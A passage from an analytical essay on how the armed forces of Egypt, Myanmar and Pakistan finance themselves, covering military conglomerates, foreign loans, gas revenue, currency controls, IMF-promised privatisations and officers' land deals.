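On 13 August, Sisi appointed a board under Ghannam that included the ministers of supply, agriculture, irrigation and planning (Vetogate, *السيسي يشكل مجلس إدارة جهاز مستقبل مصر برئاسة بهاء الغنام*, 2026). Their presence on the board does not show who controls the agency. Before the bill was ratified, Mostafa Kamel al-Sayed, a political scientist at Cairo University, warned that ministry representatives would attend the agency's meetings without a vote (El-Dabea, *Critics warn new bill places Future of Egypt above the government*, 2026).

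The agency is now formally civilian, but a serving officer still runs it and Sayigh writes that its accounts remain secret. The change in who controls the income is more important. The defence ministry had a claim on the agency when it was the ministry's responsibility. Now the president appoints the agency's board and decides which assets it receives, so he can use the money to reward the army or to depend on it less.

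### Speed, discipline and jobs

Sisi defends the army's role mainly by arguing that it works fast. When he opened greenhouses built by army engineers, he said the private sector would need three to four years just to complete the procedures for a project of that size. He also values the army's discipline and loyalty, and argues that it builds infrastructure that private companies could not afford or would not attempt.

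Problems in Egypt's civilian bureaucracy give this argument some force. Maha Abdel Nasser, an opposition member who wanted parliament to reject the Mustaqbal Misr bill, acknowledged that officials are tempted to create new institutions because existing ones are dysfunctional. Sayigh accepts that the army can be efficient at large engineering works, though he says the military makes "bad economists".

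He replies that speed is of little use if a project should not have gone ahead, as with highways and desalination plants for half-empty cities. He adds that private firms already dominated almost all the sectors that military bodies entered, and that these firms still do the building. The army's speed may also come less from discipline than from its freedom to skip tenders and issue its own licences, which would make a civilian ministry faster too.

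The agency's job figures are hard to believe. Ghannam claimed that Mustaqbal Misr created 40,000 direct and 2 million indirect jobs in 2024, or fifty indirect jobs for every direct one. He also claimed $4.3 billion in crop exports and savings on imports between 2018 and 2024, which outsiders cannot check without the agency's accounts. Sayigh finds that most work on military-managed projects is temporary and low-skilled.

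### Does the system run on foreign money?

By Sayigh's count, Egypt received about $200 billion in loans, grants, aid in kind and politically motivated investments from Gulf states and international lenders in 2013–2024. He adds $87 billion for 2024–2025, including debt write-offs and property investments, some of them only pledged. He notes that despite this help, debt service would take 64 percent of state spending in the proposed 2026/27 budget.

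An inflow of $200 billion over twelve years is about $17 billion a year. Egypt collected 2.7 trillion pounds in taxes in 2025/26, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gov't pushes to close out its IMF program before December* (2026). That is a little over $50 billion at the exchange rate of late 2026, or about three times the average annual inflow. The comparison is rough, partly because the pound lost much of its value over the period, but it suggests that taxpayers provide much more money than foreigners. Many of the foreign funds were loans, which Egypt has to repay.

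Most of the government's debt is also domestic. According to The National's *Questions over Egypt's plan to use Red Sea land to lower debt* (2026), the central budget's debt was 17.85 trillion pounds at the end of March 2026, of which 4.17 trillion, or about 23 percent, was owed abroad. The total excludes the debts of the central bank and of state bodies such as the petroleum authority.

The 64 percent also depends on the definition of spending. Egypt Today's *Egypt parliament approves LE 8.18tn budget for FY2026/27* (2026) gives 5.178 trillion pounds in total expenditure and 8.176 trillion in total "uses", which also include loan repayments. Debt service at 64 percent would be 3.3 trillion of the first total or 5.2 trillion of the second. The second is more likely, since debt service normally includes repayments. A government that borrows for short periods must repay and reborrow often,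 which raises the percentage without using up the same share of its taxes. The burden is still very heavy. The IMF expects Egypt to need new financing worth about 40 percent of GDP a year in the near term, according to Arab News' *IMF reaches $2.3bn staff-level agreement with Egypt on final loan reviews*.

Foreign money matters out of proportion to its share of revenue because Egypt needs dollars. The government can borrow pounds from state banks, but it cannot pay foreign wheat suppliers or creditors with them. By early 2024 the country was short of foreign currency. In February, the Abu Dhabi investment company ADQ agreed to a $35 billion deal for Ras El Hekma, on the Mediterranean coast. Egypt then let the pound fall sharply, and the IMF expanded its loan from $3 billion to $8 billion.

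Egypt's land deals with Gulf investors bring in less new money than their headline values. In a $35 billion deal, ADQ agreed to pay $24 billion for development rights. The other $11 billion was existing deposits converted into investments, which relieved Egypt of an obligation but brought in no new dollars. A Qatari company's $29.7 billion deal for Alam El Roum, signed in November 2025, included only $3.5 billion in cash for the land.

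This money doesn't go straight to the army either. The government will take 35 percent of Ras El Hekma's revenue once the project is operating, according to EnterpriseAM's *Mega developers take the investment zone route*. At Alam El Roum, the civilian New Urban Communities Authority gets 15 percent after the developer has recovered its costs. The army gains indirectly, because the dollars help the government keep borrowing and building. According to Sayigh, the government borrows and repays, while the president and the military spend.

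The figures support a narrower version of his claim. Foreign money gets the regime through shortages of hard currency, but Egyptian taxpayers and banks pay most of the cost in ordinary years. The rulers therefore lack the kind of independence that oil gave Kuwait's rulers. They can hide the army's money from parliament, but they still need households to pay taxes and keep their savings in banks.

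### The sales promised to the IMF

The IMF's loan conditions for Egypt have included a smaller role for state and military companies since 2022, when the government also promised financial disclosure covering military firms. Officials had proposed selling shares in NSPO companies since at least 2018 but had not completed a sale.

In December 2024, Prime Minister Mostafa Madbouly announced that Egypt would privatise ten state companies in 2025, including four military companies. Two weeks later, the IMF confirmed a staff-level agreement to release $1.2 billion. The Carnegie Endowment's *Aiding and Abetting Egypt's Behavior* (2025) suggests that the timing was probably not a coincidence and that the IMF seemed to have given up on structural reform.

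The promised sales did not happen that year. In July 2025, the IMF complained of "very limited transparency" about the finances of state and military firms, according to Reuters. The IMF's *Arab Republic of Egypt* (2026) still described a "stalled divestment agenda", with less than a year of the programme left.

The first sale came in June 2026, when the NSPO put 172 fuel stations of its Wataniya chain into a new company, Quick Fuel, and agreed to sell 10 percent of it to the energy company Taqa Arabia. Attallah and Abouhassira report in *Egypt signs deal to transfer shares in Wataniya 172 fuel stations* that Taqa Arabia can buy another 15 percent when Quick Fuel lists on the stock exchange. Taqa Arabia will also run the stations under a separate contract. الكاشف notes in *تفاصيل* that the cabinet statement gave no price.

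The army's NSPO has owned 20 percent of the buyer, Taqa Arabia, since July 2023, according to Shorouk News' *طاقة عربية تستحوذ على 10% من كويك فيول التابعة لجهاز الخدمة الوطنية*. The NSPO therefore keeps a combined 92 percent of Quick Fuel, with 90 percent held directly and 2 percent through Taqa Arabia. If Taqa Arabia exercises its full option and the NSPO sells nothing else, the combined stake will fall to 80 percent.

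A brokerage executive quoted in Al Jazeera's *استحواذ "طاقة عربية" على 10% من "وطنية* nevertheless called the deal a structural shift and the first official exit by an armed forces body in favour of the private sector. The contract gives civilian managers control of daily operations, and a stock market listing would require more disclosure. Sayigh thinks that missing land titles, poor bookkeeping and the army's reluctance to give up firms that earn cash have held back earlier listings. A government source told Al Jazeera that the sales programme covers five military companies. One of them, another fuel chain called ChillOut, had received offers from Gulf investors but was still restructuring.

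Egypt could satisfy the IMF without these sales, because the IMF set a target for total sale proceeds and did not require any of the money to come from the army. The target was about $1.5 billion by the end of the programme, and Egypt had secured $526 million by July 2026. About $420 million of that came from a wind farm, and the rest came from the finance ministry's sales of stakes in listed companies. Officials planned to raise most of what was still needed by selling shares in the state-owned Banque du Caire and Misr Life Insurance.

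In November 2026, IMF staff agreed with Egypt on the final review, which would release about $2.3 billion, including money from a separate climate facility. The head of the IMF mission welcomed the Banque du Caire share sale, according to The National's *IMF reaches deal with Egypt to unlock $2.3bn* (2026). He also said the government was committed to making state entities, including Mustaqbal Misr, follow principles of fair competition, oversight and transparency. On 25 November, Madbouly said he expected the IMF's board to meet before mid-December, according to Vetogate's *رئيس الوزراء* (2026).

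The programme expires on 15 December, and Sisi has indicated that Egypt will not seek another IMF loan. The government expects to raise about $1.5 billion from further sales in the financial year that ends in June 2027. For more than half of that year, the IMF will have no payments left to withhold under this programme if the government sells nothing.

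## How do Myanmar's generals pay for their rule?

Myanmar's army built up its companies under military rule and kept them during the decade when it shared power with civilians. In February 2021 it seized full control of the state. Its leaders rely on company profits, which the army was collecting long before the coup, and on gas revenue, taxes and money creation, which go to whoever runs the government. They did not get the large foreign loans that kept Egypt supplied with dollars. Campaigns against the regime have often focused on the companies, but the government's revenue is probably much larger than the companies' profits.

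### MEHL and MEC

The military regime founded Myanma Economic Holdings Limited (MEHL) in 1990 and Myanmar Economic Corporation (MEC) in 1997. MEHL went into beer, tobacco, mining, banking, garments, property and transport, often with foreign partners. MEC focuses more on raw materials and manufacturing, and some of its factories supply the army.

The UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Myanmar found in *The economic interests of the Myanmar military* (2019) that the army's Quartermaster General controls MEC, which the defence ministry reportedly owns outright. MEHL is formally a public company, but only soldiers, veterans, military units and veterans' associations hold its shares. In 2019 Min Aung Hlaing, then commander-in-chief, led a "patron group" of seven top officers that sat above MEHL's board of seven serving officers and four veterans.

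The mission identified 59 subsidiaries of MEHL and 61 of MEC, plus 27 affiliated businesses. It was certain it had missed some, and left out another 34 reported army businesses because it could not verify them. MEHL had 31 companies in mining and gems alone. Each group also owned a large bank, which gave it access to the international banking system even while the parent companies were under US sanctions.

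The number of companies is a poor guide to the army's income, because some pay it very little. For *Military Ltd* (2020), Amnesty International asked MEHL's partners what they paid. A shirt factory with 3,200 workers, which MEHL owned jointly with the South Korean company Pan-Pacific, had paid MEHL an average of $75,000 a year in dividends, plus rent for the land. One of MEHL's two steel ventures with POSCO had never paid a dividend. By contrast, Myanmar Brewery, a venture with the Japanese brewer Kirin, made an operating profit of $115 million in 2019. MEHL's 49 percent share was about $56 million before tax. MEHL was also entitled to 51 percent of the profits of one copper operation and 19 percent of those of Letpadaung, the country's largest copper mine.

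In 2017 the deputy defence minister valued all of MEHL at 161 billion kyat, or $119 million. This cannot have been its market value, because Kirin had paid $560 million for 55 percent of Myanmar Brewery two years earlier. At the same price, MEHL's remaining stake in the brewery was worth about $460 million.

Before the coup, business income gave the army some independence from parliament. The 2008 constitution reserved a quarter of the seats for the army, but elected members could still vote on its budget. Military spending fell from 4.1 percent of GDP in 2015 to 2.9 percent in 2018, according to figures cited by the Fact-Finding Mission. An analysis of defence budgets that the mission received suggests that the ministry declared earnings from its other businesses but not from MEC. Army leaders could also ask friendly companies for money. In September 2017 they appealed for donations to support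 operations against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, and at least 45 companies and organisations gave $10.2 million.

In 2015 Min Aung Hlaing defended the conglomerates, saying that MEC saved the army money, paid its taxes in full and used profits to help wounded soldiers and build houses for veterans. The claim about taxes has some truth. Both conglomerates were exempt from income and commercial tax from 1998 to 2011, but one ranking put MEHL third among the country's taxpayers in 2017–2018, behind its own second-placed Myawaddy Bank. Neither group published accounts, so outsiders could not compare the tax with the profits.

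### The leaked shareholder records

The best evidence of what the army earned from MEHL comes from a confidential shareholder report for 2010–11. The activist group Justice For Myanmar gave it to Amnesty International and later released the data in *How business finances the crimes of the Myanmar military*. Amnesty considers the document authentic, partly because a list that MEHL later filed with the government confirms significant parts of it. MEHL acknowledged Amnesty's letters but did not dispute the findings.

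MEHL paid its shareholders almost 108 billion kyat in dividends between 1990 and 2011, of which 95 billion went to military units. Amnesty converts the total to $18 billion, which greatly overstates the army's income because the conversion uses the official exchange rate of about 6 kyat to the dollar. The unofficial rate ranged from about 100 kyat in the early 1990s to 1,250 in 2007. At those rates, the dividends were worth between $86 million and $1.1 billion in total.

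The true figure is probably in the lower part of that range. In 2010–11, the 95 units under Western Command, which covers Rakhine State, received 1.25 billion kyat. That was about a quarter of the average yearly total paid to all shareholders since 1990, so total payments had probably grown a good deal by then, and the kyat was weak at the time. Amnesty values Western Command's dividends at $208 million, but at 1,250 kyat to the dollar they were worth $1 million, or a little over $10,000 per unit.

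The same exchange-rate correction applies to individual officers' dividends. Min Aung Hlaing owned 5,000 shares in 2010–11 and received 1.5 million kyat in dividends, worth $250,000 at the official rate but only about $1,200 at 1,250 kyat to the dollar. Dividends alone did not make senior officers rich, though they may have earned far more from contracts, gifts or family companies.

Shares in MEHL, the military's conglomerate, were a good investment. Soldiers could buy them for 1,000 kyat each, according to Myanmar Now's *Activists expose shareholders of MEHL, the military's secretive conglomerate*, and Min Aung Hlaing received 300 kyat per share in a year, a return of 30 percent before inflation. Justice For Myanmar told the outlet that loyal soldiers who rose through the ranks could buy more shares. The records also list dividends that MEHL withheld from deserters, dismissed soldiers and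 Major Aung Lin Htut, a prominent defector.

By 2019, MEHL had 381,636 individual shareholders and 1,803 institutional ones, mostly military units. The institutions owned about a third of the shares, although units had received 88 percent of the dividends up to 2011. If all shares pay the same dividend, most of the money now goes to serving and retired soldiers instead of their units.

Outsiders cannot trace how units spent their share. Amnesty argues that the money helped pay for military operations, and that even spending on pensions or hospital bills supported those operations, because the army would otherwise have paid for them from other funds. That is reasonable, but payments of about $10,000 a year were too small to equip a battalion.

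### Gas, gems and taxes

The coup gave the generals direct control of the Myanma Oil and Gas Enterprise (MOGE), the state company that collects much of the government's income from offshore gas. Foreign companies help produce the gas and pipe most of it abroad. MGR Online's *พม่าพบแหล่งก๊าซในเขตทะเลลึกเพิ่มอีก 2 จุด ปริมาณสำรองกว่า 109 ล้านล้าน ลบ.ฟุต* (2026) lists four fields that have produced gas commercially. Shwe, in the Bay of Bengal, supplies China. Yadana and Zawtika supply power stations in Thailand, and the Thai company PTTEP operates both. Yetagun is so depleted that PTTEP has planned to withdraw.

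In 2023, US officials described MOGE as the regime's largest source of foreign revenue, worth hundreds of millions of dollars a year. It is the part of the regime's income most like Gulf oil revenue. But Myanmar has about 54 million people, so even $1 billion a year would come to less than $20 per person, far too little to buy public acceptance as Kuwait did.

The exports are also falling. Yadana and Zawtika once met 15 to 20 percent of Thailand's gas demand, according to a Thai government spokeswoman quoted by the Thai news site RYT9 in August 2026. By 2026 Myanmar supplied about 9 percent of Thailand's gas, according to CNA's *How Thailand's gas bet is driving up costs*. Part of this drop may reflect Thailand's purchases of liquefied gas from elsewhere, but Yadana's output is certainly declining. In May 2026, PTTEP's chief executive and Myanmar's energy minister discussed drilling more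 wells at Yadana, according to The Nation's *Myanmar and PTTEP discuss gas output and pipeline security plans* (2026). They also discussed a newer field, M3, whose gas would go to Myanmar's own power stations and earn no foreign currency.

New gas projects will take time to produce export income. Campaigners quoted in DVB's *Activists warn offshore gas projects and Russian deals to fuel Myanmar regime* (2026) expect the M-10 block in the Gulf of Martaban to start earning money for the regime in 2028, if production begins on schedule. In June 2026 the president's office announced two deepwater discoveries with a combined 109 trillion cubic feet of gas. That estimate comes from seismic surveys and early drilling, and a deepwater field usually needs years of foreign investment before it earns income.

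The government's income from gems is much harder to estimate. The Fact-Finding Mission cites investigations that found smugglers take jade worth tens of billions of dollars a year into China, while only a small fraction passes through official sales and is taxed. The army receives only part of the jade's value, because miners, traders, rebel groups and individual officers also take shares. MEHL, MEC and 26 of their subsidiaries held jade and ruby licences, so the army earned money from gems even when it did not run the whole government. The coup also gave it control of the licensing system, the official gem sales and the state timber enterprise. Smuggling makes timber revenue hard to measure too.

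Taxes probably bring in more than any of these. Before the coup, Myanmar's tax revenue was only about 6 or 7 percent of GDP, one of the lowest shares in the world, but still came to more than $4 billion a year. The regime could not take over all of this revenue, because many people responded to the coup by withholding money. They stopped paying their electricity bills, and civil servants, including some tax collectors, went on strike.

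### Forced conversion and central bank lending

The regime uses its control of the central bank to take money from people without formally taxing them. For example, it makes exporters exchange part of their dollars for kyat at an official rate well below the market rate. The required share was 25 percent until the central bank cut it to 15 percent from January 2026, according to The Nation's *Myanmar cuts export FX conversion to 15%, lifting Thai trade* (2026). The official rate was 2,100 kyat to the dollar, while the market rate was about 4,400.

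Suppose an exporter earns $100. Under the old rule, he had to exchange $25 for 52,500 kyat, although those dollars were worth 110,000 kyat on the market. He lost 57,500 kyat, or about $13, so the rule worked like a 13 percent tax on exports. At the new share of 15 percent, he loses about $8. Exporters can exchange the rest at a separate online rate, which is also below the market rate, so their full loss may be larger.

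The bank can then decide who gets the dollars. Under rules it announced in November 2026, it sells foreign currency to importers in three instalments, only for goods it considers necessary and after reviewing each application, according to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Myanmar Allows Advance Import Payments, Extends Export Earnings Retention Period* (2026). If it charges less than the market rate, an approved importer profits just from getting the dollars. This lets officials hand out something valuable that never appears in a budget as spending.

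The regime has nonetheless relaxed the rules for exporters by cutting the conversion requirement and letting them keep their foreign earnings for 45 days instead of 30. Exporters can hide sales or trade across unofficial border crossings, so they are the kind of taxpayer that Bates and Lien expect to get better terms. The changes lowered the charge and allowed more time, but exporters did not gain a say in policy.

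The government can also borrow newly created kyat from the central bank. It uses this money to pay soldiers and suppliers, who spend it although there are no more goods for sale than before. Prices tend to rise, and everyone who holds kyat loses purchasing power. The government needs no tax collectors for this, and its opponents lose as much as supporters who hold the same amount of kyat. People can reduce their losses by buying dollars, gold or goods. The more they do this, the fewer goods the government gets for each kyat it creates.

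Parliament approved borrowing from the central bank in October 2026, according to Frontier Myanmar's *US lifts sanctions* (2026). DVB's Burmese service reported that the government had proposed a loan of more than 2 trillion kyat and then requested over 7 trillion in supplementary funds. These sums were worth about $450 million and $1.6 billion at the market rate of late 2025, though the central bank may provide only part of them. The service also reported that parliament had approved a high-interest export loan from Belarus. Radio Free Asia reported that the price of the dollar rose further after two loan plans were approved.

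### How the amounts compare

These figures cover different years, and some are only rough orders of magnitude.

| Source of money | Best available figure | Who pays | Available to the army before the coup? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEHL dividends | 108 billion kyat in 1990–2011, worth $86 million to $1.1 billion | MEHL's customers, mostly at home | Yes |
| MEHL's share of Myanmar Brewery | About $56 million in 2019, before tax | Beer drinkers | Yes |
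| MEC | No published profits | Customers at home, including the army | Yes |
| Gas through MOGE | Hundreds of millions of dollars a year | Buyers in Thailand and China | Only through the state budget |
| Taxes | More than $4 billion a year before the coup; probably less soon after it | Households and firms | Only through the state budget |
| Forced currency conversion | About $130 million per $1 billion of exports under the 25 percent rule; about $80 million under the 15 percent rule | Exporters | No |
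| Borrowing and supplementary funds in 2026 | Requests for more than 2,000 billion and 7,000 billion kyat | Holders of kyat, for the part that the central bank creates | Only through the state budget |

Brewery profits and dividends overlap because MEHL pays dividends from its share of the profits. Justice For Myanmar puts the military's profits from its business with Kirin at 45.57 billion kyat ($33.5 million), which is of the same order as MEHL's share of the 2019 profit.

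The army's official budget was also much larger than its dividends. In 2018 the budget was 2.9 percent of GDP, or about $2 billion, which is more than MEHL paid out in two decades at even the most generous market exchange rate. MEC's profits and the profits that MEHL reinvested could narrow the gap, but they would have to be enormous to close it. The companies gave the army money that parliament could not withhold, but they could not have replaced the state as its main source of funds.

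### Sanctions since 2021

Soon after the coup, the United States blocked about $1 billion of Myanmar's reserves in New York. It sanctioned MEHL and MEC in March 2021 and the state gem and timber enterprises in April. The European Union sanctioned both conglomerates that April and MOGE in February 2022. In June 2023, the United States sanctioned two state banks that handled much of the regime's foreign currency. From that December, it barred Americans from providing financial services to MOGE, though it did not freeze all of the company's assets.

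Some foreign companies left, but their businesses often kept operating. Kirin announced soon after the coup that it would end its partnership with MEHL in Myanmar Brewery, and many people in Myanmar boycotted the brewery's beer. Kirin left in January 2023 by selling its stake back to the brewery. That made MEHL the sole owner, entitled to all the profits, though the brewery had lost many of its customers. TotalEnergies withdrew from the Yadana gas field in 2022, but PTTEP took over as operator and Thailand continued to buy the gas.

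Sanctions had a clearer effect on arms purchases, which they made harder at least for a time. Tom Andrews, the UN special rapporteur on Myanmar, reported in *Banking on the Death Trade* (2024) that the regime's purchases of weapons and related supplies through the international banking system fell from $377 million in the 2022 financial year to $253 million in 2023. Exports from companies in Singapore dropped by about 90 percent after the Singaporean government investigated the trade. But purchases through companies in Thailand doubled, and the regime moved transactions from the two sanctioned banks to another state bank, the Myanma Economic Bank.

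In July 2025, the United States lifted sanctions on several military-linked companies and their owners, two weeks after Min Aung Hlaing wrote a flattering reply to a letter from President Donald Trump about tariffs. US officials denied a connection. The decision did not cover MEHL, MEC or MOGE. In October 2026, the United States also removed a relative of a conglomerate's chair from its sanctions list, according to Frontier Myanmar. Such removals matter more as a signal to banks and investors than as direct income for the regime. A bank that expects further easing may be more willing to accept a customer from Myanmar.

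### Min Aung Hlaing as president

Min Aung Hlaing, who led the coup, kept control of the government's revenue when he became president in April 2026. As president, he controls MOGE, the finance ministry and appointments to the central bank. His formal control of MEHL may have weakened, however, because the constitution treats a soldier who becomes president as retired from the army. In 2019 the commander-in-chief led MEHL's patron group. If that arrangement still applies, Min Aung Hlaing's successor as commander-in-chief now leads the group.

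In August 2026, the authorities detained three senior MEHL officials in a corruption investigation. *Myanmar military conglomerate officials arrested in rare corruption probe* (Aung Naing, 2026) reports that the case exposed wider dealings in imports and raised the question of whether investigators would pursue generals close to Min Aung Hlaing. Import deals are an obvious source of illicit profit in Myanmar because officials ration dollars and import licences. The arrests may be an effort to stop theft, a struggle among officers over that profit, or both.

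### Conscripts, savers and donors

The generals have long lived apart from most civilians. They moved the capital to Naypyitaw, a purpose-built city far from Yangon, and soldiers have their own hospitals, schools and bank. But the generals' income has not removed their need for recruits. In February 2024, after heavy losses to rebel forces, the junta began to enforce a conscription law that covers men aged 18 to 35 and women aged 18 to 27. It announced plans to call up about 60,000 people a year, and has drafted men first. Many young people fled abroad or joined the resistance to avoid serving.

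Conscription suggests that the regime could not attract enough volunteers at a wage it was willing or able to pay. Higher pay might have helped, but soldiers also have to be willing to fight other citizens. Forcing men to serve costs the army little, but it then has to stop them from deserting with their weapons.

Inflation has made the regime's dependence on the population less visible. In June 2020, a dollar cost about 1,380 kyat at the rate Amnesty International used. By December 2025, the market rate was about 4,400, so savings in kyat had lost more than two-thirds of their dollar value. A shopkeeper who refuses to pay income tax still helps fund the regime whenever she holds kyat. The regime needs her to keep accepting its currency, whether or not she agrees with its policies. Inflation also erodes soldiers' wages and dividends.

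Many people also fund the opposition. The National Unity Government, which politicians from the elected parliament and their allies set up after the coup, raises money through online donations, bond sales and cryptocurrency, outside the banks that the military controls. The regime can survive without most of these people's consent, but it cannot ignore their donations. The authorities claimed to have identified more than 2,700 donors to one of the National Unity Government's fundraising sites and arrested 21 people for sending it money, according to The Straits Times' *Myanmar arrests 21 over alleged donations to opposition-linked fundraising platform*.

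## What have business foundations done for Pakistan's army?

Pakistan's army last seized power in 1999 and has shared it with elected governments since 2008. The armed forces control welfare foundations that own factories and a bank, two contractors that earn their income mainly from public works, and housing authorities that sell land. These businesses have made many officers better off, but they earn far too little for the army to do without tax money.

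### Trusts, contractors and land authorities

The Fauji Foundation (*fauji* means soldier) grew out of a fund that British India's government set up in 1942 to resettle soldiers after the war. The fund received two rupees a month for each combatant, according to Business Recorder's *Fauji Foundation Chronology of evolution and major developments*. Pakistan inherited a share of the fund at independence, and its civilian government held the money until 1953, according to *About Fauji Foundation*, an account by FWEL, a company in the Fauji group. From 1954, the Foundation's managers invested much of the money in factories instead of paying it out to veterans.

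The Foundation is legally a charitable trust for former servicemen and their families. These beneficiaries hold no shares in it, so they cannot claim dividends as the shareholders of Myanmar's MEHL can. A Foundation official, interviewed in Newsline's *Brigadier (retd.) Syed Mujtaba*, said the government had no involvement. Yet he also said that the Foundation's committee of administration owned it and was chaired by the secretary of defence, a government official.

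| Body | Legal form | Who controls it | Main activities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fauji Foundation | Charitable trust, 1954 | A committee under the defence secretary | Fertiliser, cement, gas, food, banking |
| Army Welfare Trust | Registered society, 1971 | Army headquarters | Property, farming, security services |
| Shaheen Foundation | Charitable trust, 1977 | Air force | Insurance, airport services, radio |
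| Bahria Foundation | Charitable trust, early 1980s | Navy | Dredging, paint, travel, maritime works |
| Frontier Works Organisation | Army engineering body, 1966 | Army engineers | Roads, tunnels, toll collection |
| National Logistics Corporation | State body, 1978 | Army officers, formally under the planning ministry | Freight, road building, border terminals |
| Defence Housing Authorities | Separate public bodies in the main cities | Officers and the defence secretary | Housing plots and city services |

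The Frontier Works Organisation began by building the Karakoram Highway to China, and the National Logistics Corporation began by clearing a backlog of cargo at Karachi's port. When the government pays them to build a road, their income comes from the treasury, like the fees of Egypt's Engineering Authority. Tolls and private freight bring in money from outside the treasury. In 2016, the Carnegie Endowment reported that the National Logistics Corporation had more than 7,200 staff, 2,500 of them serving soldiers. The corporation had also illegally invested three to four billion rupees in the stock market.

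### What the listed companies earn

Several Fauji companies trade on Pakistan's stock exchange and publish accounts, so outsiders know more about them than about military firms in Egypt or Myanmar. The largest earners are Fauji Fertiliser and Mari, a gas producer. Fauji Fertiliser reported an after-tax profit of about 65 billion rupees ($230 million) in 2024, and Mari reported about 77 billion in the year to June 2024. The Foundation owns a little over 40 percent of Fauji Fertiliser and 40 percent of Mari, so its share of these profits was roughly 60 billion rupees.

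Other companies in the group earn much less. In 2023, Fauji Cement made a profit of 7.4 billion rupees on sales of 68 billion, and Fauji Foods made 0.6 billion on sales of almost 20 billion. Those profits were about 11 percent of shareholders' equity at Fauji Cement and 4 percent at Fauji Foods, in a year when the central bank's interest rate reached 22 percent. Army ownership therefore does not seem to guarantee easy profits.

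Fertiliser profits are a stronger candidate for rent, because Pakistan has long sold natural gas to fertiliser makers at reduced prices. But private competitors got cheap gas too, so at least that part of Fauji Fertiliser's profit comes from being a fertiliser company rather than from its military backing.

### From farmland to an officer's profit

Individual officers gain more directly from housing. A Defence Housing Authority acquires farmland, lays out roads and utilities, and divides the land into plots. It can pay landowners partly in rights to finished plots, so it needs less cash at the start. It sells some plots to civilians and allots others to officers for well below the market price.

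Suppose, with invented figures, that an authority buys 100 acres for 10 million rupees an acre and spends another 10 million an acre developing them, for a total of 2 billion. Roads, parks and mosques take half the land, and the other half yields 400 plots of an eighth of an acre. Each plot therefore costs 5 million to produce, and civilians will pay 15 million for one.

The authority sells 300 plots to civilians for 4.5 billion and allots 100 to officers at cost, for 0.5 billion, leaving it a surplus of 3 billion. An officer who pays 5 million and resells at the market price gains 10 million, so the 100 officers together gain 1 billion. This involves no treasury spending or parliamentary vote, but the authority forgoes the extra 1 billion it could have earned by selling those plots to civilians.

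Only part of this gain is rent, because any developer who turns fields into serviced plots adds value. If a private developer with the same costs could sell each plot for only 12 million, because buyers trusted its land titles and security less, 3 million of the 15 million would come from the army's name and powers. The officer's profit also depends on civilians wanting to live there, so this unofficial part of his pay loses value if the property market falls.

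### Siddiqa's thesis and the army's reply

Ayesha Siddiqa argues in *Military Inc.* that business interests give officers a stake in political power, and that power brings them more business. A general who expects a plot of land, and later a post in a foundation company, has reason to resist politicians who might take these away. Siddiqa also blames civilian leaders, who offered the army economic favours in the hope of staying in office.

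Defenders of the Fauji Foundation reply that it funds itself and looks after people whom the state would otherwise neglect. PNI's *Fauji Foundation* maintains that the Foundation has never relied on money from the defence ministry or army headquarters. The brigadier who spoke to Newsline said the government had done it no favours. He added that the Foundation had gradually left the sugar business when the industry became politicised, which suggests that it does not seize every opportunity. Not all the foundations can claim financial independence, however, since the government provided about half of the Shaheen Foundation's starting capital.

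The Foundation's head told the newspaper Daily Times that its charitable status exempts about 2.5 billion rupees of its yearly income from withholding tax. That income is small compared with the profits of Fauji Fertiliser, which is liable for corporate tax as an ordinary company. The Foundation's charitable status also does not protect everything it sponsors. Dawn reported that a judge ruled the Foundation's university was a separate body and had to pay zakat, a compulsory Islamic levy.

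The Foundation provides real but probably modest welfare. It gave stipends to more than 4,000 medical students over three years and runs a centre for artificial limbs. On its website, quoted in Newsline's *Business in Jackboots*, the Foundation claims nine million beneficiaries and 16 billion rupees of welfare spending since it began. That comes to about 1,800 rupees per person over several decades.

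The Fauji Foundation says about 80 percent of its commercial profits go to welfare, while unnamed experts put the share below 5 percent, according to ThePrint's *Stake in PIA to UAE deal, Fauji Foundation*. Part of the gap could come from what each side counts as profit, since the same welfare budget is a much larger share of the dividends that reach the Foundation than of everything its companies earn. Neither percentage is very useful without a published breakdown.

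### The coups of 1958, 1977 and 1999

The coup of October 1958 does not support the idea that business interests drove the army to seize power. If they had, the army would have had large businesses before its coups, and a threat to them would have helped cause one. Neither was true in 1958. When General Ayub Khan took over, the Fauji Foundation was four years old and none of the other bodies in the table existed.

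Aparna Pande of the Hudson Institute offers an explanation that fits the 1958 coup better. She argues that a cohesive army filled a vacuum left by weak parties, discredited legislatures and a politicised judiciary, and presented each intervention as a rescue of the existing order. Her explanation does not require the army to own businesses.

General Zia-ul-Haq overthrew Zulfikar Ali Bhutto in July 1977, after months of protest over a disputed election. Much of the military economy came after the coup, including the logistics body in 1978 and the Bahria Foundation in the early 1980s. According to ThePrint, the Fauji Foundation's assets grew from 152 million rupees in 1970 to 2.06 billion in 1982. But inflation accounts for some of that increase, and Bhutto's civilian government held office for about half of the period. The sequence supports the second half of Siddiqa's argument, that power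 brings business, more than the first half.

By 1999, the army had extensive business interests to protect. But General Pervez Musharraf's allies seized power that year after Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif tried to dismiss him as army chief. The two men had also fallen out that year over fighting with India. Sharif had been friendly to military business, and both Fauji Cement and the army's bank, Askari, date from his first term in the early 1990s. These economic favours evidently did not protect him once he tried to choose the army's commander.

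Siddiqa's thesis better explains why the army keeps its influence between coups. Officers with land and company posts have more to lose if civilians gain full control. This explanation is hard to test because civilian governments have rarely tried to take the businesses away. They may have held back out of fear, or because they had more urgent problems.

Pakistan's private business owners have not consistently opposed the army. The Carnegie Endowment treats Pakistan as an intermediate case between Latin America and the Middle East, with both powerful business families and an interventionist army. It finds that Pakistan's army has often seen private business as an ally, while Egypt's army sees it as a potential political challenger.

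### The investment council and the field marshal

In June 2023, Prime Minister Shehbaz Sharif's government created the Special Investment Facilitation Council to attract foreign money, especially from the Gulf, into farming, mining, energy and technology. The prime minister chairs its top committee, the army chief takes part, and a serving officer coordinates its work. A law passed that year protects the council's members from prosecution for decisions they make in good faith.

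The case for the council resembles Sisi's case for using the army in Egypt. An investor in Pakistan may need approval from several ministries and a province, and may worry that the next government will cancel the deal. A body that includes the army chief can speed up approvals and outlast a cabinet. But it also gives the army influence over investment in sectors where army-linked companies do business. A private firm that wants a mining licence may conclude it needs a military partner, even if no one tells it to find one.

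The army chief's position became much stronger in November 2025, when parliament passed the 27th constitutional amendment. It made Field Marshal Asim Munir chief of defence forces, which places him above the heads of the navy and air force. He keeps his rank and immunity from criminal prosecution for life. Parliament can strip him of his rank only by the procedure for impeaching a president.

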